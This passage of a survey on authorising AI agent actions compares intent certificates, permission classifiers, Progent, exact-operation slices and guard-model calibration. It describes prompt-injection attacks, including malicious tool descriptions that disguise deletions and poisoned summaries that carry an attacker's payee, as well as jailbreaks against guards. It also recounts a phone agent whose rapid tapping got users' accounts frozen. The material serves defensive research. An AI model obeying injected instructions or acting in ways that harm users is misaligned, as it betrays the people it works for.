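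The server then chooses one of six outcomes. "Deny" and "clarify" stop the action. "Draft", "preflight" and "confirm" keep it pending without carrying it out, and only "execute" lets it happen immediately. The rules apply in this order:

1. If static policy forbids the action, deny it.
2. If the classes conflict, deny the request or split it.
3. If the request has several steps, issue a separate certificate for each.
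4. If confidence is low, ask the user to clarify.
5. If the action is high-risk, require confirmation and a preflight check.
6. If confidence is medium, make a draft or run a preflight check.
7. If confidence is high and the risk is low, execute.

Confidence is first used in the fourth rule, and a high score leads to immediate execution only for low-risk actions. The third rule covers requests such as "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". The first certificate allows the agent to read and summarise. Once the user approves a record, the server issues a second certificate for the deletion, so the agent never has access to the delete tool while it searches.

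### What the design guarantees

Let $V_S$ be the set of tools that static policy makes visible, and let $P_C(t) = 1$ if certificate $C$ allows tool $t$. The agent sees

$$V_C = \{\, t \in V_S : P_C(t) = 1 \,\} \subseteq V_S$$

Since the server builds $V_C$ by removing tools from $V_S$, no certificate can add one. Suppose the office agent may read and export, and a manipulated classifier returns "read, export, delete, admin". The agent still gets only read and export. The server also accepts an individual call only if static policy allows it, the certificate is valid, and the call matches the certificate, so no certificate can override a refusal by static policy. This guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, provided every call goes through the server.

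Confining the agent to the request requires two more conditions. The certificate's classes and limits must be no broader than the request. Each tool's real effect must also stay within the server's estimate, a condition that a "read" tool would violate if it also emailed a copy of the file to someone. If both conditions hold, everything the agent executes stays within the user's request. Zhu and Wang stress that a high confidence score does not establish either condition.

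The certificate must also come only from the user's own message, so that an order hidden in an attachment does not count as part of the request. Long conversations make this separation harder. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines agents that condense earlier turns into a model-written summary when they run out of context space. If a system derives its policy from the summary, the policy can include an attacker's bank account that the summary carried over from a document. This can happen even when the summariser and the policy generator both work correctly. The proposed fix allows only the user's own words to change a payee that the user has stated.

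Checking calls one at a time can miss a disclosure that results from several permitted calls together. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes an assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, propose meeting slots and send the proposal. The slots it offers could still depend on the fact that one busy block is a confidential interview, which the user never agreed to disclose. A certificate that allows all three steps would probably not prevent that disclosure.

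### How well language models write certificates

The guarantee about static policy follows from logic, but whether certificates are narrow enough has to be tested. Zhu and Wang gave 55 synthetic requests to each of three open-weight models and compared the resulting certificates with ones they had written themselves.

| Model | Intent classes right | Resource limits right | Effect limits right | Review mode right | High-risk requests marked for immediate execution |
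|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 58% | 91% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73% | 18% | 78% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 18% | 78% | 69% | 0% |

The models were much better at classifying actions than at specifying which records each action should cover, but each model still misclassified 8 to 15 of the 55 requests. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the best limits but also most often recommended running high-risk actions immediately, so accuracy on one field does not reliably predict accuracy on the others. Those recommendations do little damage in this design because the server overrides them and sends high-risk actions to review. A system that followed them would have executed most of the high-risk actions.

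Simple hand-written rules did better on resource limits, getting 90% right, but they got the classes right for only 68% of requests. Those figures come from a different set of 176 requests, which Zhu and Wang generated from their own templates, so the rules may just have suited the templates. All three language models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well write better certificates.

A second pilot tested the models as planners on 54 attack tasks each. Hiding tools reduced the share of unsafe proposals from 50% to 44% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 89% to 59% for Llama, and from 93% to 70% for Qwen. Most of the protection came from the call check, which accepted none of the remaining unsafe proposals.

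### The end-to-end trials

The main experiment combined the components, with the same three models writing the certificates and choosing the tool calls. Zhu and Wang ran each of 34 synthetic tasks three times per model, for a total of 306 trials. Twelve of the tasks were benign, and 22 were attacks or ambiguous requests.

In 40 of the 198 attack or ambiguous trials, the server accepted a draft that went beyond the request. None of these drafts led to a completed action. Zhu and Wang still count them as failures, because a draft stays in the system and somebody may approve it. Llama left 6 unsafe drafts in its 66 trials, GPT-OSS-120B left 16 and Qwen left 18.

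All 40 arose in requests to create something. In 24, the agent proposed a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a malicious tool description led the model to submit a deletion disguised as a "create" action. The label was plausible in both groups, so a more accurate intent classifier might not have helped. The certificates lacked exact amounts and a reliable way to detect disguised deletions.

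A smaller run on 12 tasks modelled on other researchers' benchmarks produced similar results. The server accepted unsafe drafts in 5 of 24 attack or ambiguous trials, and all 5 involved inflated amounts or deceptive tools. It accepted no unsafe drafts in the 6 trials where a document contained an injected instruction.

None of the 198 trials ended in a completed unsafe action, but they are weaker evidence than 198 independent trials would be because they consist of 22 tasks run nine times each. With 198 independent trials, zero unsafe actions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. If each task counts as one observation, the limit rises to about 13%.

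It is also unclear how much the certificates contributed to the result. The underlying system already turns risky writes into drafts, and Zhu and Wang did not run the same models on that system alone. In their scripted test with 176 requests, the system without certificates also completed no unsafe action. The certificates did eliminate every failure on a broader measure in that test, but this measure counted a failure whenever an unneeded high-risk tool was visible, even if the agent never used it. Certificates are meant to hide such tools, so the improvement mostly confirms that the software works as designed.

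Ordinary users got poor results, as none of the 108 benign trials finished without review. In 36 of them, the user got a draft to approve. Another 67 failed because the model made a malformed tool call, 1 failed because it named an unknown action, and 4 ended with a question to the user. A retry or a better model might fix the malformed calls, which accounted for most of the trials. The slowest 5% of runs took at least 10 seconds with two of the models and at least 50 seconds with Llama.

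The mix of tasks partly explains the zero in the end-to-end trials. The benign tasks that Zhu and Wang name are creations, updates, deletions and exports, which their rules usually send to review. In the scripted test, 44 of 102 benign requests finished without review, with or without certificates. An agent that mainly answers questions about records would presumably interrupt its user much less often than the end-to-end trials suggest.

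### What stricter limits would cost

Zhu and Wang then tested whether stricter certificates would have stopped the 40 unsafe drafts. They standardized the models' varying field names, such as "limit" and "itemLimit", and rescored the recorded trials under tighter rules.

| Rules applied to the recorded trials | Unsafe drafts (of 198) | Benign drafts (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Original certificates | 40 | 36 |
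| Strict check of the limits | 15 | 15 |
| Strict check plus standardised matching of calls | 0 | 15 |
| Forced review of high-risk actions only | 40 | 36 |

The strict check removed 25 unsafe drafts and 21 legitimate ones. Standardised matching then removed the other 15 unsafe drafts without removing any more legitimate ones. Requiring review changed nothing, since every unsafe case was already waiting for review. Under the strictest rules, only 14% of benign trials produced anything for the user to approve.

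These figures probably overstate safety, because Zhu and Wang wrote the rules after looking at the failures. The rules may fit those 40 cases better than new ones. The figures may also understate usefulness, because nobody reran the agents. An agent that received a refusal might have added the missing limit and tried again, which would have recovered some of the lost drafts.

Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks, attacks and reference certificates themselves, without independent annotators. They did not test the defence with real users or with attackers who adapted to it.

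### A confidence score nobody has checked

The certificate's confidence field is supposed to hold a calibrated score or a band, but Zhu and Wang report no ECE or any other comparison between the scores and how often the labels were right. Their one test of the confidence bands uses twelve invented cases with scores already assigned, and checks that the server routes each case as the rules require. They list "calibrated classifier implementations" among the work still needed before production use.

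This gap matters less than it would for a system that relies on a threshold alone. The server determines an action's risk level from the tool and its estimated effect, and it requires confirmation for high-risk actions at any score. An inflated score can therefore remove the review only from low-risk actions, while a score that is too low causes needless questions. Poor calibration mostly makes the agent annoying to use, but reading counts as low-risk, so an agent that confidently reads the wrong records may still bring confidential data into the conversation.

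### How much a narrowing classifier removes

A separate experiment in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives a better idea of what a developer gains and loses at different thresholds. A classifier predicts which of 15 permissions a task needs. The agent gets a permission only if its department's fixed ceiling, the classifier and a list of forbidden combinations all allow it.

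The ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the agent's permissions, weighted by severity, compared with granting everything. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%, and the forbidden combinations added no measurable benefit. The percentage also rises when the system removes permissions that the task needed, so it has to be read together with how many tasks could still go ahead.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 synthetic tasks and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on another 100. The thresholds in the table are the scores required to grant high-, medium- and low-risk permissions. "Excess" is the total severity of the unneeded permissions granted to a task, averaged over the 100 test tasks. Severity is 3 for a high-risk permission, 2 for a medium-risk one and 1 for a low-risk one.

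| Thresholds | RoBERTa: excess | RoBERTa: tasks with all needed permissions | Haiku: excess | Haiku: tasks with all needed permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 84% | 2.88 | 90% |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 79% | 1.12 | 89% |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 79% | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 73% | 0.67 | 78% |

Even at the loosest setting, RoBERTa withheld a necessary permission from 16% of tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a model would be practical only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision averaged at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were needed. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. When a classifier can only narrow permissions, its mistakes don't endanger security, but they still stop people's work.

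Noyan also acknowledges that an attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much. The department's ceiling would still hold, but that layer removed only 27.9%.

### When a task needs more permissions halfway through

Sometimes nobody can tell from a request which permissions the agent will need. A user might ask an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says, and the email might ask it to post a summary of recent emails to Slack. The agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack, neither of which the user mentioned. One of those emails could contain an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

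*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a policy that can change during the task. A language model writes the first version from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. After each proposal, a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. Updates that allow no new calls take effect automatically, and the rest need approval. A manipulated model can therefore propose adding email forwarding, but can't add it without approval.

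On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues got the 1.0% figure by automatically approving every expansion, to simulate a careless user. The approval step therefore blocked nothing, and the drop shows how well the model wrote policies. The first policy alone had already cut the share to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions that required approval, so reviewing them properly might not burden people much.

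*The Same Zero* (2026) rates the proven narrowing rule separately from the rest of Progent. The proof holds for any attack within its assumptions, while an observed attack rate can change with new attacks. But the proof doesn't show that the first policy was narrow enough, and *MetaPermit* (2026) points out that language models can write different policies for similar tasks across runs.

### Authorising exact operations

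Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, go further and let the user's request grant permission for exact operations. OAuth, the standard that lets a program act on a user's account with a web service, can permit transfers in general but doesn't tie that permission to the one transfer the user asked for. A fixed limit doesn't solve this either, because an agent allowed to spend up to $500 could still pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

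Suppose a user wants to pay off a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account, but only if the balance is above $1,000. The user signs the written request, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the call Chase should receive. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice:

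$$\text{transfer}(\text{my account},\ \text{Citi},\ b/4) \quad \text{provided that } b > 1000$$

Here $b$ is the Citi balance. Citi signs the figure it returns, so the agent can't make one up. If Citi reports $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. For a payment of $301, or $300 to anyone else, Chase asks the user first.

The slice ties an exact amount to a particular action, which the certificates behind the 24 inflated drafts did not do. It needs no intent classes or confidence score, so there is nothing to calibrate. The weak point is now translating the request into code. If the model's program breaks the grammar and two retries don't fix it, the server authorises nothing. If part of the request depends on something the server can't determine, such as "the third email address in my contacts file", no call will match that part, and the server asks the user.

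Sharma and colleagues tested 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing a value, using another tool or skipping a condition. After they rewrote the tasks to be fully explicit, all 100 ran without any extra question to the user, compared with 71 with the original wording. The servers blocked all 634 off-task calls in both versions, but "blocked" here means that the server asked the user for permission, so the result doesn't show whether users would refuse.

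The perfect score on the 634 calls is less impressive than it looks, because once the program is right, software compares each call with it exactly, and a changed amount can hardly get through. The translation was the harder test, and two of the researchers checked all 100 sets of slices by hand and found them correct. But these requests were clear and all the necessary tools were available, so the figure of 71 is probably closer to what an agent would face with requests as people write them.

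Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are mostly harmless, since a wrong program would let an attacker's call through only if it matched that call by chance. This argument is convincing for attacks, but less so for honest mistakes. If a request is easy to misread, the agent and the server may misread it the same way, especially if they use similar models, and the server would then approve the wrong payment without asking.

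A similar risk arises when an agent rewrites a vague request to avoid a permission dialog. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent could replace "the third email address" with the actual address, highlight the change and have the user sign the new text. A compromised agent could insert an attacker's address instead, and the only safeguard would be the user noticing it before signing.

Unlike a certificate in Zhu and Wang's design, a mistranslated slice can also authorise an action that no fixed policy has approved. But the two approaches are compatible, because Sharma and colleagues treat fixed access rules as a separate layer that can run alongside theirs. With a $500 limit in place, a server that misread $100 as $1,000 would still refuse the payment, but one that misread it as $400 would let it through.

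## The case that intent can be estimated but not verified

Bhatia and Neuman doubt that anyone can have a record of how often intent labels match what users actually wanted. Both approaches described so far assume that a label is right or wrong and that someone can find out which. A developer who sets a threshold needs to know how often past labels were right, and Zhu and Wang needed reference certificates to score their models against.

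Proponents of this view focus on the point after an agent has proposed an action but before the action takes effect. A system can ask whether the action would follow the rules, for example by staying under budget and touching only permitted files. It can also ask whether the action would do what the user wanted. Developers call a yes to either question "verified", but afterwards they can confirm only the answer about the rules.

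Suppose the office agent may export at most 500 records at a time. A user asks for "our current customers", and the agent exports 480. We can tell from the log that the agent kept to the limit, but not whether the user meant to include the 60 customers who have cancelled but paid until the end of the month. The system can ask for feedback, but Bhatia and Neuman consider feedback a noisy substitute, because people judge a decision differently once they have seen how it turned out. A user who accepts the file may have wanted exactly those records, or may just not have minded the difference.

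### Three problems with thresholds

A system still has to turn an estimate of intent into a decision to act or stop. Bhatia and Neuman take their example from Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Progent. *SoK* proposes dividing a trust score by a risk score. Trust is higher when the agent's information comes from reliable sources and its plan uses reliable tools. Risk is the largest of three scores, for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far the damage could spread. The system lets the agent act if the ratio is high, asks the user if it is middling, and blocks the action if it is low.

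Bhatia and Neuman think this structure is right but leaves open how to set the cutoff. One problem is that risk has no agreed scale. In a case study of a phone agent that buys tickets, Shi, Du and colleagues put the risk at 0.9 and require a trust-to-risk ratio of at least 1.2. If trust can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1.11, so even a perfectly trustworthy agent would fail. At a risk of 0.8, a trust score of 0.96 would be enough to pass. It is hard to see how a developer would determine whether the risk of buying a ticket is 0.9 or 0.8.

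A second problem, which Bhatia and Neuman call the calibration paradox, would remain even if everyone agreed on the scale. A developer tunes a cutoff by comparing scores with outcomes, but nobody can observe whether an action matched the user's intent. Developers use acceptance rates and corrections instead, and Bhatia and Neuman argue that these measure users' complacency and tolerance.

Finally, a strict threshold produces so many confirmation prompts that users stop reading them. The resulting mistakes can go unnoticed because careless and considered approvals look the same in the log, whereas a loose threshold causes visible harm when the agent does something unwanted. This weakens the earlier argument for being cautious when the right threshold is uncertain, which depends on checks catching mistakes.

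### Separate reports, and more confidence for permanent actions

Bhatia and Neuman recommend that systems report the two answers separately. For the customer export, the system might tell the user that the file is within the 500-record limit and has an estimated 85% chance of matching the request. They expect critics to say that this only relabels the problem, and reply that the user can at least see the uncertainty. This is a fair reply, but the user will also want to know how often such estimates are right, and the calibration paradox applies to that question too.

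Bhatia and Neuman also want the required confidence to depend mainly on how hard an action is to undo. An agent might need a score of 0.70 to move a file to a bin that keeps it for 30 days, and 0.99 to delete it permanently. Shi, Du and colleagues already count irreversibility as one of three risk factors, but Bhatia and Neuman would make it the main one because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. It is also easier to assess, since a developer can often tell from the tool whether its effect is reversible but usually has to guess how much harm a miss would do.

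How easily an action can be reversed doesn't determine how much harm it does. A thank-you note sent by mistake can't be unsent, but it rarely matters. Shutting down a hospital's booking system for an hour could do serious damage, even though the shutdown is easy to reverse. Reading is the most awkward case for an office agent. It looks reversible because it changes nothing in the system, but Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that no protocol can undo an inappropriate reading of an email. A developer who considered only whether the data could be restored would let the agent open the payroll file on a weak guess about the user's intent. *SoK* handles this case better because it scores confidentiality separately.

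Stopping can also be irreversible. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user's assistant pays a holding deposit on an apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. Suppose wrongly disclosing the documents counts as a loss of 50 and losing the deposit as a loss of 20. The user loses the deposit whether or not the demand was legitimate, so stopping has the lower expected loss only when the risk that the demand is illegitimate is above 20/50, or 40%. The threshold was 2% for a check that counted as a loss of 1.

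That doesn't mean the agent should hand over biometric data when the risk is 39%. The user knows better than the developer what the deposit and the documents are worth, so Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user the choice before it stops. For steps that can be undone, they would attach the undo action to the permission so that another company's agent also has it. They worry that easy recovery would tempt developers to lower their thresholds, and suggest that every rollback should count against the agent that caused it. They have not measured this effect in real systems.

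### Why a bare score should not cross a company boundary

Suppose a user's assistant sends a letting agency a request with an intent score of 0.93. The agency's agent can trust the score, make its own estimate, or ask for the evidence behind it. If it trusts the score, it adopts a judgement made under another company's norms. It often can't make its own estimate without the original conversation, and sending that conversation would expose the user's private data.

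Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it naively. Without a score, the recipient knows it has to judge for itself, but a score of 0.93 looks like a fact. They would have the sender either include a summary of the evidence that doesn't reveal the conversation, if such a summary is possible, or omit the score.

The evidence on where scores come from supports Bhatia and Neuman, though they describe the impossibility of transferring trust without the underlying data as a conjecture. One company's 0.93 may be a softmax output and another's a number that a language model wrote, and Kim and Kang found that token scores change with the prompt even when the answer doesn't. The agency could still learn from scores it can't reconstruct by recording how often requests scored around 0.93 later led to disputes. This would give it a score calibrated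 to disputes, which might be enough for its purposes, but the record would become unreliable whenever the assistant's developer changed the model.

### A different argument from undecidability

Shi, Du and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify agents in advance, but their reason is mathematical. They argue that no verifier can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever break a given set of permissions on any input. Given any program, one can build an agent that simulates it and then deletes the root directory if and only if the program finishes. A verifier that could always determine whether such an agent is safe could also determine whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

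Rice's theorem can apply to clear rules as well as to intent. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of an undecidable property. A server can still enforce the limit by checking each refund before it pays. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) explains that the theorem applies when the agent can run arbitrary programs and the system tries to decide from a program what it will do. A single refund call is only a tool name and an amount, so the server can check it without predicting a program's behavior. If the agent submits a script instead, the server has to predict what the script will do, unless it also checks the script's calls as they happen.

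Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agent safety becomes decidable, though still intractable, when context, values and running time are bounded.

Bhatia and Neuman cite the undecidability argument but say their claim doesn't rest on it. A machine that could solve the halting problem could check in advance whether each agent would stay within its refund limit. It still couldn't tell whether "our current customers" included the 60 who had cancelled, because the request doesn't define the term.

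### What "Verifiable Intent" verifies

Bhatia and Neuman's main example of misleading language is Verifiable Intent, a standard for purchases by AI agents that Mastercard developed with Google and announced in March 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the introduction to the specification, describes a version 0.1 draft that links signed records into a chain. The user's card provider signs a credential for the user that is valid for about a year. The user then signs either a final purchase or limits within which the agent may shop.

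In the specification's example of a final purchase, the user confirms the exact contents and price, three tennis balls for $5.99, and the agent only passes them on. In its example of shopping within limits, the agent chooses a racket and some balls for under $300 from a shop called Tennis Warehouse, and signs the final payment and checkout records itself. Its authority lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.

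When the purchase happens, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant. The product name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. The user can also sign a list of allowed items, but without one, a child's racket for $290 from the right shop would seem to pass. According to the specification, the check provides evidence that the agent stayed within the signed limits. The specification doesn't cover dispute resolution.

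In the announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) asks how people can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked" and says consumers need verifiable evidence that agents will follow instructions. But he describes the standard itself as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. Bhatia and Neuman consider the cryptography sound and note that the protocol doesn't claim to enforce open-ended instructions. They object to the name because it could lead auditors and users to think that someone has solved the harder problem.

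The limits also depend on the agent's interpretation of the user's request. Verifiable Intent is aligned with Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which the agent drafts the authorisation text and the user approves it on a trusted screen. The signed record includes the agent's understanding of the user's prompt. If the agent has misunderstood and the user doesn't notice, the signed record will contain the error. Mastercard calls translating delegated intent into enforceable limits the "decisive challenge".

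Both specifications may still change. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* that the companies had contributed them to the alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, which will develop them further.

### Calibrating to a substitute

Developers can calibrate an intent classifier against a substitute for intent, such as annotators' labels or users' corrections. Errors in the substitute then distort the calibration in a predictable way.

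Suppose that when a classifier gives a score of 0.95, it has understood the user 95% of the time, so the score is perfect. The annotators who check it are wrong 10% of the time, whether the classifier was right or not. They mark it as right in 90% of the cases where it was right and in 10% of the cases where it was wrong:

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

The measured accuracy is 86%, so the perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 looks overconfident by 9 points. If the developer recalibrates to these labels, the 0.95 becomes 0.86, and an agent with a threshold of 0.90 starts asking unnecessary questions about these requests. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would have a measured accuracy of only 90%, so no recalibrated score could reach the 0.99 that a permanent deletion might require.

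User corrections can push the measurement the other way. If a classifier understands 80% of requests, and users report only half of its errors and never complain about correct interpretations, the developer sees no complaint about 90% of requests. A score of 0.90 then looks calibrated, although the real error rate is 20%, twice what the score implies. This distortion is more dangerous because the agent acts when it should have asked.

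Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give a formula that covers both cases:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a + (b - a)\,m$$

Here $m$ is the true accuracy, $a$ is the chance that a wrong answer is marked as right, and $b$ is the chance that a right answer is marked as right. Neither collecting more examples nor taking a majority vote among annotators generally removes the distortion, but a developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve for $m$. In the first example, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back 0.95. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, the developer only needs the average error rate in each group of similar scores, not which labels are wrong.

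An experiment in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows how easily a developer could overlook the problem. Classifiers trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 points on average. A classifier trained and tuned on data with 10% random label errors was underconfident by 4.6 points, yet its ECE was 6.4%, close to the clean models' 7.0%. Only one run used that error rate. The label errors affected both training and temperature scaling, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

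Hanada and Futami's method also weakens the calibration paradox. They show that, under certain conditions, a developer can estimate annotators' error rates without true labels by measuring how often two annotators agree on high-scoring and low-scoring examples. Being unable to observe the truth therefore doesn't by itself make calibration impossible.

These conditions are hard to meet for intent, though. The annotators' errors must be independent given the true answer, but two people who read the same vague request are likely to misread it in the same way. The error rates must also be the same at every score, but requests that confuse the classifier probably confuse annotators too. The method also assumes that a true answer exists. Bhatia and Neuman say both that intent is hidden in the user's mind and that it has no formal definition. Better statistics might help if intent is only hidden,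 but not if the user never thought about the customers who had cancelled, because then there is no right answer for a score to match.

### Enforcing the request as expressed

A defender of intent classifiers can reply that a system needs to enforce only what the user asked for, not what they privately wanted, which is all Zhu and Wang claim for their certificates. Copty and colleagues similarly define user intent as the objective that the request and its context express. This makes many labels checkable. Anyone who reads "send me every customer record as a spreadsheet" can see, even a year later, that "export" is right and "read" is wrong. For clear requests like this, the reply seems to work, and a score calibrated against careful annotators is roughly what a developer needs.

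Labeling intent by majority vote works less well when the words allow several readings. "Clear my Friday" could mean that the agent should cancel the meetings, decline them or move them to another day. If seven out of ten annotators choose "cancel", the majority label records the most popular reading, and an agent that follows it will cancel the meetings even if the user wanted them moved.

Other requests are clear but incomplete. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes the task as turning "partially specified human purpose" into something that binds the agent's actions. Somebody has to supply the missing part. An agent told to book a flight under $400 can follow the instruction exactly and still choose one that leaves at 5 a.m. and requires two changes of plane.

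The missing information can also concern how the agent does the job. Shi, Du and colleagues describe a reported incident from December 2025 in which a phone agent, the Doubao AI Phone, tried to buy tickets for its users. In their reconstruction, the agent had permission to tap the screen and did so every 50 milliseconds, so the apps flagged it as a bot and froze users' accounts. The users had asked for tickets and the agent had the permission it needed, so neither a correct intent label nor a check of its static permissions would have stopped it.

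Finally, people sometimes ask for the wrong thing. If a user types "delete the June records" but means July, a system that follows the request as written will delete June, and annotators who see only the message will mark this as correct. A preview that names the month and the number of records gives the user a chance to notice the mistake before the deletion runs.

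## How well calibrated current classifiers are on ordinary requests

Researchers have measured calibration mostly for guard models, seldom for classifiers that label intent, and hardly ever on requests made to agents.

### Guard models in 2024

The baseline comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested nine guard models on twelve datasets in 2024. The table gives the average ECE for each of the six models that can classify prompts, measured over seven sets of prompts before and after the three repairs described earlier. The last column gives the probability each model assigned to "safe" when the prompt was a single space.

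| Guard model | Average ECE | With temperature scaling | With contextual calibration | With batch calibration | "Safe" for a space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% | 90.5% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% | 53.1% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
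| Llama-Guard2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% | 98.9% |
| Llama-Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% | 75.5% |

WildGuard did best, but its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data and 68.1% on 239 prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. All 239 were harmful, so Llama-Guard must have labelled many of them safe with high confidence.

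Most of the guard models were overconfident. On a test set of 1,725 prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence above 0.90. A developer who accepted every label above that threshold would let these models decide most cases without review.

The last column shows how strongly some guards favor one label when the prompt has no content. WildGuard and Llama-Guard2 rated a single space almost certainly safe, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave it a 71% chance of being unsafe. When the prompt was just the word "unsafe", which is not a request, Llama-Guard's probability of "safe" fell from 75.5% to 18.2%, while WildGuard's fell only to 92.0%.

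Recalibrating the guards helped little. Temperature scaling lowered the average calibration error by at most 2.2 points, partly because Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one dataset and used it on all the others. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from the same source as the test data worked better. Contextual calibration improved five of the six guards by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and batch calibration made all six worse.

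Contextual calibration raised WildGuard's average ECE by almost ten percentage points, because it pushes the guard's predictions strongly towards "unsafe". On OpenAI's moderation data, where about 69% of the prompts are safe, the ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. It fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful prompts, so testing on harmful prompts alone would have hidden the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, prompts that an attacker has rewritten to get past a model's safety training. WildGuard detected them well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE. If both figures cover the same labels, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from correct labels whose scores were too low, so an agent relying on WildGuard would make many needless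 checks.

Three of the other guards must have been confidently wrong on a good number of the jailbreaks, which is a more dangerous problem. Their ECEs on the jailbreaks were 69.3% for Llama-Guard, 59.6% for Llama-Guard2 and 54.4% for Aegis-Guard-Permissive. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 50%, so underconfidence alone can't push the ECE above 50%.

The guards were better calibrated on models' answers to these jailbreaks, with an ECE of 13.1% for WildGuard. Liu and colleagues suspect that a jailbreak changes the form of the prompt more than the form of the answer. If the same holds for agents, a classifier given the proposed tool call may produce more reliable scores than one given only the user's wording.

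### Scoring the text instead of the label

Most guards output a label and use the probability of that one word as the score. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that this teaches a guard to rely on whatever fragment best separates safe from unsafe text in its training data. They gave several guards each prompt a little at a time and found that the unsafe score often jumped from low to close to 1 when a suspicious phrase such as "credit card details" appeared.

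Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, reverses the question. It hides some of the words in a prompt and measures how well it can fill them back in, first on the assumption that the prompt is safe and then on the assumption that it is unsafe. It can do this because its base model, LLaDA, learned to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, while most language models only learn to predict the next one. The score is the difference between the two results:

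$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

If the words are about 7.4 times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe", then $s$ is 2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 88%. Every hidden word contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase should have less influence.

The conversion to a probability assumes that safe and unsafe prompts are equally common. If only 2% of an agent's requests were unsafe, the same evidence would give a probability of about 13%. A developer who knows how often unsafe requests occur can correct for this by adding one constant to $s$. Without the correction, the score would cause many needless checks.

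LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error of 8.75% over seven datasets, the lowest of 13 guards. Lek and colleagues highlight the comparison with the largest Qwen3Guard model, which had 13.8%. Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model, was second lowest at 9.5%, and WildGuard was third at 10.9%. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, had 12.7%, so newer guards are not reliably better calibrated than older ones.

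It isn't clear how much of LLaDA-Guard's lead comes from the scoring method. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly, its AUPRC, a measure of how well the scores rank unsafe text above safe text, fell from 0.916 to 0.889. They compared ranking and F1 in this test, but not calibration. LLaDA-Guard also differs from the other guards in its base model and training data.

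One of the seven datasets, PHTest, consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Office requests can look dangerous in the same way, such as when people ask to kill a process or wipe a test table. LLaDA-Guard labelled 88% of the PHTest prompts correctly, the largest Qwen3Guard 80% and WildGuard 77%. Their expected calibration errors were 15.1%, 23.5% and 23.8%, each well above the model's own average.

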